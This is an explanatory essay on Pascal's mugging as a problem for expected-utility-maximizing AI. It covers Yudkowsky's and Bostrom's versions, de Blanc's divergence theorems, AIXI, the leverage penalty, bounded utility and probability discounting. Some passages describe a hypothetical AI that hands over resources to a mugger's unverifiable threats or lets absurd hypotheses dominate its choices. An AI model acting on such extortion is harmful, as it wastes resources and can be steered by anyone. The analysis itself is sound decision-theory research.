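# Pascal's mugging and expected-utility-maximizing AI

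## What is Pascal's mugging, and why was it posed as a problem about AI?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know the outcome. A stranger asks for a few dollars and, without offering any evidence, promises an enormous reward or threatens an enormous harm. The stranger is very unlikely to be telling the truth, but the stakes are so large that an agent that multiplies them by their probability hands over the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in October 2007 in *Pascal’s Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue two years later.

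### Utilities and priors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* defines utilities as numbers that represent how much an agent values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* gives the example of a bet on a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected utility of 0. An expected-utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it takes the bet.

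A utility function assigns a utility to every outcome. A function that assigns one unit for each happy day is unbounded, because an outcome could contain any number of happy days. A function that assigns n/(n + 100) to n happy days is bounded, because the utility increases with every extra day but never reaches 1.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. For example, a doctor who knows that one person in a thousand has some disease starts from 1/1,000 before reading a patient's test. No such frequencies exist for hypotheses about the whole world, and one standard proposal is to favour the simple ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object or hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity because a one-line program prints it, while the record of a million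 fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. The Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, covers all computable hypotheses and halves the probability for each extra bit of program length. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits more than its rival therefore starts out about a million times less probable.

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss. Many objections to the wager depend on the odd properties of infinity. For example, by the wager's reasoning, a person who lets a coin toss decide whether to believe has the same infinite expected utility as a believer. These objections do not apply to the mugging, because the mugger only promises or threatens finite amounts.

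### Five dollars or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. By his account, our world is a simulation, and he is in contact with whoever operates it.

The arrows are Donald Knuth's shorthand for repeated exponentiation. A single arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the power, so 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat that step, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, a number with more decimal digits than there are atoms in the known universe. With four arrows, the value of each tower sets the height of the next, for 3↑↑↑3 rounds.

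A short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, and each further arrow lengthens it by a few bits at most. The Solomonoff prior depends on a program's length, not on its running time or memory use. An extra arrow therefore lowers the probability of the threat by a modest factor but increases the number of victims enormously. Pascal's mugging arises because the utility at stake can grow faster than the penalty for complexity.

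Yudkowsky grants that the rest of the stranger's story is complex. "Magic powers" is a short phrase in English, but a full specification of the outer world, its operator and the stranger's link to it would be long. The story's prior probability is therefore tiny, though not nearly small enough to offset 3↑↑↑↑3. If the probability were written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it would remove only a few million digits from a number with too many digits to fit in the universe. The product would still be, for any practical purpose, 3↑↑↑↑3.

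Only the rare numbers that are both huge and easy to describe cause this trouble. A typical million-digit number has no pattern for a program to exploit, so the shortest program for it must contain more or less the whole number, which takes about 3.3 million bits. For such numbers, the prior for a threat against exactly that many people shrinks roughly as fast as the number of people grows.

Yudkowsky posed the problem about an AI because a program might not reject the mugger's offer as people do. He observed that people laugh it off and plan on the assumption that the mugger is a philosopher after some quick money, but he could not say what rule justifies this. Perhaps people have an instinct against arguments that anyone could make to them, or perhaps they ignore small enough probabilities. He said that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. A program would not have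 this doubt unless someone wrote it in. "An AI is its code", he wrote, and an AI that ran on a practical approximation of Solomonoff's method would compute the probabilities, multiply them by the utilities, and act on the result, even if that meant giving no weight to the fate of the Earth. He considered penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory, but disliked this solution because it would also favour the view that the galaxies are small lights on a painted screen.

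This does not depend on the AI's goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips. Someone threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine gives up a tiny amount of resources, and the machine complies even if its credence in the threat is only 10⁻¹².

The problem arises even if nobody makes a threat. An agent that weighs all computable hypotheses already considers the mugger's, as well as others in which 3↑↑↑↑3 lives depend on whether it opens a window. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a random person in a stadium crowd. There is some positive chance that this person would repay the gift of a wallet with an astronomical number of happy days, so the maximizer should offer it, then do the same with the next person. When Yudkowsky returned to the problem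 in 2013, he considered the loss of five dollars less serious than the effect on the agent's decisions in general. Hypotheses with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, in which the agent's slightest action affects 3↑↑4 people (a number with over three trillion digits), would dominate every decision. Even less likely hypotheses involving 3↑↑5 people would dominate those, and the expected-utility sum might not converge.

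### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story with much smaller numbers and no measure of complexity. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will return the next day with double its contents, or ten times its contents. When Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal, who is carrying 10 livres, reasonably replies that he thinks he is far less likely to get 20,000 livres than 100, because he doubts the mugger has that much money.

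So the mugger stops offering money. He now claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with the power to grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal's credence in these powers (the probability he personally gives to them) is one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. His credence that the mugger has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, is one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the trade exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, and the expected gain is

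(10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99 utils,

or "nearly 100", as the mugger says. Pascal finds no flaw in the arithmetic. He wonders aloud whether he might be confused about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal gives him the wallet.

By then Pascal has granted that his utility function is unbounded and additive, so that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. He has also granted that he is not averse to risk and does not value a benefit less for coming later. The mugger hints that he could do without these last two concessions, and moderate risk aversion or discounting would only require him to promise more. A ceiling on utility would be a more serious obstacle, because no promise could be worth more than the ceiling. Less obviously, Pascal also concedes a single credence for every promise the mugger might make, before he hears the promise.

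Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that Bostrom's stakes are too small to show the problem Yudkowsky had meant. The number 10¹⁸ is a little under 2⁶⁰, so any hypothesis that takes more than about sixty bits to specify already has a low enough prior to offset it. Yudkowsky was quite willing to give a random person less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of being lord of the simulation. Offsetting a googol of lives (10¹⁰⁰) takes only about 332 bits. Offsetting a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, would take more than a googol bits, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although anyone can write the number down as 10^(10^100). Because the complexity penalty is exponential, the stakes must grow by double exponentiation or more to exceed it.

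This seems right as a point about Yudkowsky's agent. Bostrom's Pascal could keep his wallet by lowering a single credence, but Yudkowsky's agent can't do the same because it derives its prior from program lengths. Still, Bostrom's dialogue isolates the danger of fixing a credence before hearing the offer, and a reply in the same issue of the journal *Analysis* addressed that danger directly.

### Should credence fall as the promise grows?

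*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) describes a game in which one player names a number, the other player then names one, and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In a variant, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is equivalent to the original game, and Pascal and the mugger are playing it when Pascal says "10 quadrillion" and the mugger says something bigger. Baumann finds it implausible that Pascal's credence should be independent of the amount promised. A promise of 1,000 utils deserves less belief than a promise of 10, as Pascal himself had reasoned about the 20,000 livres.

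*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers how quickly an agent's credence must fall as the promised reward grows. If credence falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can overcome the agent's doubt by promising more. If the two keep pace, an agent that rejects a small promise will reject every larger one. If credence falls faster, large promises become worth less than small ones, but the agent's choices then depend on how the offers are divided. It might agree to 2,000 separate requests for a penny, each with a small reward attached, and refuse a single request for $20 with the same total reward. Holden Karnofsky derived this faster fall in GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011). In his model, the value of actions follows a bell curve around zero, and a claimed value of X has an error as large as X. The claim is then worth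 X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X. His result depends on the bell curve, which gives extreme values far less probability than a Solomonoff prior does.

Hiller and Hasan (2023) challenge Baumann's idea in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal now sets his credence that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), which keeps the expected gain below a millionth of a day for any x. The mugger then introduces his Boss. Whenever he would have offered x days, she has arranged for 2ˣ of his colleagues to silently promise the same. Pascal had guessed that the chance of an offer of x days was 1/2ˣ. The 2ˣ colleagues cancel that factor, so his expected gain, added up over all possible offers, grows without limit. It still does if he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to reflect how mad the story is. A steeper formula with 2ˣ in the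 denominator would solve the problem, but when asked what justifies it apart from his wish to keep his wallet, Pascal has no answer.

There is also a positive reason not to lower credence much as the mugger promises more. A 2010 forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, points out that the mugger relies on the same magic whatever he promises. Belief in the promise should then depend on the probability that he has the magic, and hardly at all on the amount. The Solomonoff prior behaves in much this way. It makes a threat against 3↑↑↑↑3 people less probable than a threat against ten only by the few extra bits needed to describe the larger number. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that anybody who can imagine such a large number can imagine an equally small probability. The answer in the thread was that an agent has to calculate its probabilities and cannot choose them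 freely. Baumann's advice is therefore sound for a person who can adjust his credences as he listens, but Yudkowsky's AI could follow it only with a different prior. One such prior includes a leverage penalty, which reduces the probability of being in a position to affect N others in proportion to N.

### Do opposite possibilities cancel?

The mugger's hypothesis may be cancelled out by an opposite one. For each world in which paying saves 3↑↑↑↑3 people, there may be another in which paying kills them. If the two are equally probable, the agent can ignore both and consider only its five dollars. Critics of Pascal's wager have long made a similar argument, in which the possibility of a god who rewards only atheists offsets the possibility of one who rewards believers.

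Hiller and Hasan make their argument through a mysterious stranger, who steps into the alley and asks what would happen if Pascal declined the mugger's offer. One of the mugger's friends might grant him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for declining. That is outlandish, but so was the original offer, and the mugger's trick is to draw attention to remote possibilities on only one side of the choice. Hiller and Hasan ignore the remote possibilities on both sides when they pair off one to one, with equal probabilities and equal rewards. They still count small probabilities that don't pair off this way, such as the risk that a drive in a car will make the climate worse, which is slight but greater than the chance that it will make the climate better.

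One objection to this is that the mugger has said what he will use his magic to do, and people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. Hiller and Hasan reply using Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A being with nearly unlimited power would be unlikely to demand a wallet, while an ordinary swindler would, so the demand is evidence that the mugger lacks the powers he claims.

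They may well be right about the direction of the evidence, but the reply needs more than that. Yudkowsky had already explained that cancellation is easier to argue for in the original wager, where infinite rewards all look the same size, than with finite rewards, which have definite sizes and probabilities. A commenter argued that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP is exactly as likely to save the universe as to destroy it. The reply was that these are different scenarios, and that an AI which actually calculated their probabilities would not be biased towards finding them equal. A probability difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, is still 3↑↑↑↑3 for practical purposes. Even if the difference happened to favour keeping the money, the agent would be doing the sensible thing for an absurd reason, and an equally tiny imbalance could tip its next decision the other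 way.

Hiller and Hasan concede that some of these possibilities may be objectively likelier than others, but claim that Pascal, from his perspective, has no reason to value one set above the other. This is believable of a human, whose credences are too coarse to reflect a difference in the trillionth decimal place. But an agent with a Solomonoff prior assigns each hypothesis its own probability, fixed by the lengths of the programs that produce it, and nothing about those lengths makes the probabilities of a hypothesis and its mirror image exactly equal.

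## Can the agent's beliefs be set so that its expected utilities add up?

An agent that weighs all computable hypotheses has to add up infinitely many terms to get an expected utility, and such a sum may have no total. Suppose hypothesis n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the agent gets n units of utility when hypothesis n is true, the terms are 1/2, 2/4, 3/8, 4/16 and so on, and they add up to exactly 2. If the probabilities stay the same but the agent gets 3ⁿ units instead, the terms are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on. Each term is 1.5 times the one before, so the running total grows without limit.

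Yudkowsky suspected that a Solomonoff prior combined with a utility function that counts lives would behave like the second sum. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that it does, and that the same holds for a much wider range of priors and utility functions.

### De Blanc's theorem

In de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), an agent acts by giving the environment a number, and the environment returns another number, to which the agent assigns a utility. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and remembers the results. Its hypotheses are functions from inputs to outputs, and it gives positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen.

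De Blanc also assumes that these probabilities have a computable lower bound, meaning that some procedure can take any program and return a positive number no larger than the probability of the hypothesis that the program computes. Nobody can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, but it meets this condition because a hypothesis with a 20-bit program, for example, has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. Finally, De Blanc assumes that the utility function is computable and unbounded.

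Let k be any input that the agent has not tried. Number all possible programs, and let B(x) be the largest output that any program numbered up to x gives on input k, ignoring programs that never finish. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow too fast for any program to compute. B also exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose instead that some computable function were at least as large as B from some point onwards. Adding a constant to it would give a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. But a program can refer to its own number, by a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938, so some program, with number p, returns F(p) on every input. B(p) is then at least F(p), which contradicts F being larger than B everywhere.

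De Blanc uses this to build hypotheses whose utilities are too large. For each j, the new hypothesis uses the program that produced the record output B(j). On inputs the agent has already tried, the hypothesis repeats the known results. On any other input, it runs the record-holding program, searches possible outputs until it finds one whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value (very good or very bad), and returns that output. The search always succeeds because utility is unbounded. The hypothesis is computable and fits the data, so the agent must give it nonzero probability.

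That probability may be very small, but it can't shrink as fast as B grows. The step from a program to its hypothesis is mechanical, so the lower bound on the hypothesis's probability is computable from the program's number. Let q(j) be the largest value of 1 divided by this lower bound, over all programs numbered up to j. Since q is computable, B exceeds it infinitely often, and each time it does,

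utility ≥ B(j) ≥ q(j) ≥ 1/probability.

Multiplying the utility by the probability then gives at least 1. A series with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more does not converge, so input k has no finite expected utility, and neither does any other untried input.

A bounded utility function avoids this. If every outcome's utility is between −100 and 100, the expected utility must be too, because the probabilities add up to 1. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. Diminishing returns are not enough, because an agent that values n happy days at the logarithm of n, or at the logarithm of that logarithm, still has an unbounded utility function. The search in de Blanc's construction takes longer to find a good enough output, but it still finds one.

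### An agent that cannot rank its options

This leaves the agent with no basis for choosing, which is worse than if it simply paid the mugger. If the enormous utilities are all positive, paying and refusing both have infinite expected utility, and losing five dollars doesn't change an infinite total. If some are positive and others negative, there may be no total. For example, the running total of +1, −1, +1, −1, ... alternates between 1 and 0, but reordering the terms to take two positive ones for each negative one makes it grow without limit. In either case, no action has the highest expected utility. A real program would have to stop adding at some point, and its decision could depend on where it stopped.

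Comparing two actions hypothesis by hypothesis cancels whatever they have in common, but the remaining differences can still diverge. In de Blanc's hypotheses, all untried inputs lead to the same output, so these terms would cancel. But a small change to the construction makes the differences between input k and the other inputs diverge: each hypothesis returns the enormous output only on k and something ordinary on the others.

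De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly. The agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after any history, and its utility depends on the infinite sequence of things it perceives. If some computation can confirm that arbitrarily high utilities are possible, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. If the same is also true of arbitrarily low utilities, every policy's expected utility is undefined. More experience doesn't help, because infinitely many of the environments that cause the problem still fit the data after any finite history. By Bayes's theorem, a hypothesis that predicted the data with certainty can't have become less probable.

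De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid the problem. The agent could value something other than its own perceptions. He considers the assumption that it values only perceptions perhaps his most questionable, since this is like caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family. Without that assumption, convergence depends on the new utility function. The agent could also have an uncomputable utility function, such as one that values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. With a prior that gives the nth program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, expected utilities are then finite, because a program's output is never much more complex than the program itself. This is mathematically neat, but few people would consider complex perceptions a good outcome in themselves. The remaining options are to consider fewer hypotheses or to bound the utility function, which de Blanc calls perhaps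 "the simplest approach".

### Why AIXI escapes

De Blanc's example of an agent that compares policies this way is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts with a Solomonoff-style prior and maximizes expected reward, and no computer can run it exactly. In its usual form, however, AIXI has bounded utility. According to Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the standard definition takes each reward from a finite set and multiplies later rewards by discount factors with a finite sum. If the largest reward is 1 and the factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, no future is worth more than 1, whatever a mugger promises.

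Wyeth and Hutter replace this sum of rewards with a utility function from a much wider class, but require it to be continuous. Roughly, this means that as a history gets longer, the utilities of all its possible continuations must converge to a single value. An optimal policy exists under this condition.

Continuity also rules out unbounded utility in their setting, where the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. If utility were unbounded, at least one first step would have continuations of unbounded utility, as would at least one second step after it, and so on forever. These steps form an infinite history. However many of its steps are fixed, the possible continuations still have unbounded utility, so the utility function can't be continuous at that history.

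Bounded utility alone does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that receives a reward only the first time it takes a certain action. The reward for taking it at step t is 1 − 1/t, with no discount for delay. The reward is always below 1, and waiting one more step always increases it slightly, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

### The leverage penalty

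An agent that keeps an unbounded utility function has to change its prior instead. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considers a leverage penalty based on a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson.

Hanson's reason is that few people can be in a position to affect many others. If one person decides the fate of a million others, then at most about one person in a million has that kind of power, and an agent that does not know who it is should think it unlikely to be that person. Yudkowsky allows for shared responsibility. If at most ten people can be responsible for any one event, and at most ten events can settle any one person's fate, then a randomly chosen agent has at most a 100/N chance of being responsible for the fate of N people.

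The penalty only works in combination with the ordinary one for complexity. Consider a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe and lets the agent save N lives. With the complexity penalty alone, it contributes 2⁻ᴷ × N lives to the expected total, which can be astronomical. With the leverage penalty alone, it contributes 1/N × N = 1 life. That looks harmless, but there is such a hypothesis for every N, and infinitely many ones have no finite total. With both penalties, it contributes

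(2⁻ᴷ/N) × N = 2⁻ᴷ,

and these contributions add up to no more than 1.

Yudkowsky also uses a bargaining example to show why the leverage penalty is not enough by itself. An agent that gives the mugger's claim a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 expects its five dollars to save one life. The agent then asks whether the mugger would save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny. This smaller claim is 500 times as probable, so the agent pays the penny, again expecting to save one life.

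An agent with both penalties still has an unbounded, computable utility function, and it still gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits the data. If its expected utilities converge anyway, de Blanc's theorem implies that its remaining assumption, the computable lower bound, must fail. This makes sense because the size of the leverage penalty depends on how many people the agent could affect in the world that a program describes, and in general one has to run the program to find out. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so a procedure that has to return a lower bound for every program can't wait for each one to finish.

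Giving up the lower bound is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a speed prior, which penalizes programs for long running times, also lacks this bound, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its expected utilities would still converge only if the time penalty grew fast enough to offset the growth in utilities.

### Can evidence overcome the penalty?

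In Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Muggle", a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, and the muggle (the Harry Potter books' word for a person without magic) puts the probability at about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears a hole in the sky. The muggle is willing to believe that the mugger has strange powers, but not that he will save a googolplex of people, because that would take on the order of a googol bits of evidence. Each bit doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis, and no human could take in that many. Whatever the mugger did, it would always be more likely that the muggle's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and faked the whole experience.

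A few days later, a colleague shows the muggle some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex of people. People alive today could then affect all those lives by surviving or destroying themselves, so the muggle rejects the equations too, despite the evidence.

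The penalty is much less troublesome for numbers that fit in the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the matter within our reach could one day support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that this future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of these people at around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that prior, and he estimates that the eyes take in about a megabit per second. Looking around a room on Earth therefore gives someone ample evidence of being an early human, provided that few other beings in the universe have such experiences. So a person can accept some claims of great influence despite the penalty.

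With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, no evidence could make the claim believable. Yudkowsky's very generous limit for a century of human experience is odds of 10^(10²⁶) to one, which is nothing beside 3↑↑↑3. But an expected-utility maximizer doesn't need to believe the mugger in order to pay him. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. The probability of his claim increases from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10⁹/3↑↑↑3, and the expected benefit of paying is

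(10⁹/3↑↑↑3) × 3↑↑↑3 = 10⁹ lives.

So the agent hands over five dollars to save an expected billion lives, even though the mugger is almost certainly lying. If he had named 3↑↑↑4 lives, the N in the penalty would have cancelled the larger number, and the expected number of lives saved would still have been a billion. The agent's response depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names.

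This improves on the original agent, which a mugger could always persuade by adding another arrow. Yudkowsky was still uneasy about it, because the agent's actions seem not to match its beliefs. He thought he would refuse at first, then see the sky open and conclude that his prior had been wrong. He compared this to learning mathematics, where a person might give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then see a lemma that makes it obvious and realize that the estimate should have been higher.

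In the essay, the mugger reasonably replies that if a hole in the sky would make Yudkowsky take the claim seriously, he can't consistently give it a probability near 1/3↑↑↑3 now. Suppose he gives a one-in-a-billion chance to seeing the hole, and would then give the claim a one-in-a-million chance. By the ordinary rules of probability, he must already give the claim a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, and an expected payoff of 10⁻¹⁵ × 3↑↑↑3 is worth far more than five dollars. Yudkowsky answers that he is being incoherent, that a reasoner with limited computing power sometimes has to be, and that the mugger must actually produce the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it. This may fairly describe how a sensible person behaves, but it is incomplete as an instruction for an AI because it doesn't specify when the AI should stop updating its prior and start replacing it. Yudkowsky concedes that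 this part is "formally a tad underspecified".

### Objections to the penalty

Hanson agreed in the comments that a leverage factor seems to deal with the basic problem, but he expected people to come up with scenarios in which it fails. One commenter imagined a man who goes on television, claims to run our simulation, and promises a vast number of years of happiness to everyone who sends him five dollars and as many years of pain to everyone who doesn't. Each person decides only their own fate, so a penalty for affecting many people does not apply.

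Yudkowsky replied that the penalty should count causal nodes, the elements in a world's network of causes and effects, instead of people. A vastly long life needs a vast number of nodes, and hardly any of them can have a unique influence on all the rest. This version also protects the machine that cares only about paperclips. Hanson's argument would not, because it relies on the agent possibly having been one of the people affected, and paperclips are not people. However, counting nodes makes the penalty depend on how one divides a world into them, and Yudkowsky admitted that his calculations fail if a world has infinitely many.

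Another commenter found a case that counting nodes does not obviously handle. A mugger runs simulations of human civilization one after another. In each, he offers a few people the same deal. For five dollars, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If he is telling the truth, perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, so being one of them is not very improbable. Hanson's argument assumes that only a few decisions can settle any one person's fate. Here, an enormous number of earlier decisions can each make a tiny difference to the same later simulation, so the argument no longer gives a reason to divide by a googolplex.

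A more general complaint is that the agent should not choose its beliefs to suit its decision rule. As one commenter put it, a utility function should reflect preferences, so it makes sense to revise one that leads to the wrong actions. But probabilities should reflect the world, and vast numbers of people are no less likely to exist just because their existence would make the expected utility diverge.

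This complaint is only partly fair to Hanson. If someone picks one person out of N at random, each person's chance is 1/N, whatever decision rule anyone uses. But the sum converges only if the penalty applies to every hypothesis with enormous stakes, including those like the chain of simulations, where many people have great influence and being one of them is no great coincidence. In those cases, the main reason left for applying the penalty is that the sum would otherwise diverge.

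Yudkowsky tried to describe a reality in which the combined prior would be correct. Every computable world would exist, each with a share of reality that depends on its complexity, and each would divide its share equally among its causal nodes. He called this quantity "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name for something he said he did not understand. This picture suggests that the two penalties are consistent, but gives no reason to think reality is like that.

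Yudkowsky still knew of no better prior for an AI. In his essay, he originally called the problem "semi-open" because somebody might soon find a flaw in his proposal or think of a better one. A commenter objected that even if the proposal was right, nobody yet had arguments strong enough to justify building it into an AI. Yudkowsky agreed and changed it to "wide-open".

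## Can a limit on utility, or a rule to ignore tiny probabilities, solve the problem?

An agent can keep its prior and instead change how much it values outcomes, or how it treats small probabilities. De Blanc's theorem gives a reason to bound utility, because expected utilities are then always finite. But a bound keeps the agent from paying the mugger only if the bound is low enough.

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver is 10⁻¹⁶, and the wallet is worth 1 util. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than 10¹⁵ utils to him. However many happy days the mugger promises, his offer is worth at most

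10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 0.1 utils,

and Pascal refuses. If the bound is 10²⁰, a large enough promise is worth up to 10,000 utils, and Pascal pays. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, makes the same point: with a high enough bound, an expected-utility maximizer still pays the stranger.

The bound protects Pascal only if it is lower than the price divided by his credence, which here is 10¹⁶ utils. The mugger can therefore also succeed by becoming more believable. If a good conjuring trick raised Pascal's credence to 10⁻¹⁴, the offer would be worth up to 10 utils even with a bound of 10¹⁵ utils.

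### Why bound utility, and where?

One argument for bounded utility does not depend on Pascal's mugging. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness means it can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. Independence means that if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y if the alternative is the same in both cases. Continuity means that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers Y to a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is small enough, and prefers the gamble when that chance is large enough.

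These axioms allow unbounded utility if every gamble has finitely many outcomes, but not if they also cover the St. Petersburg game. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ if this takes n tosses. With prizes in utils, the expected utility is (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ..., or 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. Even a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of playing has infinite expected utility. Any chance of playing, however small, is therefore better than one happy day, which violates continuity. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this point back at least to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965.

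Restricting the axioms to gambles with finitely many outcomes would exclude the gambles Yudkowsky's agent faces, because it weighs infinitely many hypotheses in every decision.

The axioms do not determine where the bound should be. A bound of 10¹⁵ happy days is only about 34 billion lives of 80 happy years each, roughly four times the number of people alive today. An agent that counted every day equally up to that limit would assign no value to additional days beyond it.

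A utility function that approaches its bound gradually has a similar problem. If an agent values n happy days at n/(n + 100), the second million days add about as much utility as the first seven minutes. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a coin toss. Option A gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. An agent that is very close to its bound at 10¹⁰ years chooses A, giving up the extra years to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

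To resist threats, an agent also needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas find this limit even less plausible, because further years of misery do not seem to matter less as they accumulate. An agent with such a limit would sometimes refuse an enormous reduction in suffering if accepting it made the remaining suffering slightly more likely.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

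Probability discounting leaves utility unbounded but treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. If the threshold is one in a million, Pascal ignores the 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger will keep his promise, however large the promised reward. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed something like this in a letter of 1714.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) defends the rule to ignore tiny probabilities because expected-utility maximizers can needlessly end up, with high probability, poor and "on death's door". The usual argument for maximizing is that it gives the best average result over many choices. Monton replies that people live only once, and not long enough for the average to be relevant.

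Kosonen describes a more extreme case in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Satan will create a vast number of happy planets if the coin lands on heads and torture everyone on Earth for the next fifty years if it lands on tails. Pascal plans to accept all 20 million offers, although the chance of ever getting heads is less than one in a googolplex, because the number of planets is large enough to outweigh that low probability.

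Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) replies that Monton's argument is weaker in ethics, where many people's choices jointly determine how well the world goes. If enough people take long shots, some will succeed. But this takes a very large number of attempts when each has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of success. If muggers robbed all eight billion people on Earth every day for a thousand years, and each mugger independently had that chance of being honest, the expected number of honest ones would be about 0.3.

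Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, wanted instead to solve the Pasadena game, a coin-tossing game whose expected value depends on the order in which one adds up the gains and losses. According to Wilkinson, Smith argues that agents with limited time and computing power can't measure probabilities exactly, so any rule they follow must allow a margin of error. He concludes that because every plausible theory permits them to ignore outcomes with probability 0, they may also ignore outcomes with probabilities slightly above 0.

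A fixed margin, below which agents may ignore probabilities, would stop the mugger. But Smith prefers a margin that varies with the gamble. If a gamble has finitely many outcomes, his margin is smaller than the probability of the least likely one. The mugger's offer has only a few outcomes, so Pascal couldn't ignore any of them. Wilkinson also objects that a rule for ignoring small probabilities would need a margin of its own. If agents may ignore probabilities below ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually any probability.

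### Can the threshold be made to work?

If an agent ignores each outcome whose probability is below some threshold, its choices depend on how finely it divides the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the agent has a 50% chance of ten more happy years. If it distinguishes a million equally likely ways those years could go, each has a probability of one in two million. The agent then ignores them all and gives no value to the chance of ten more years.

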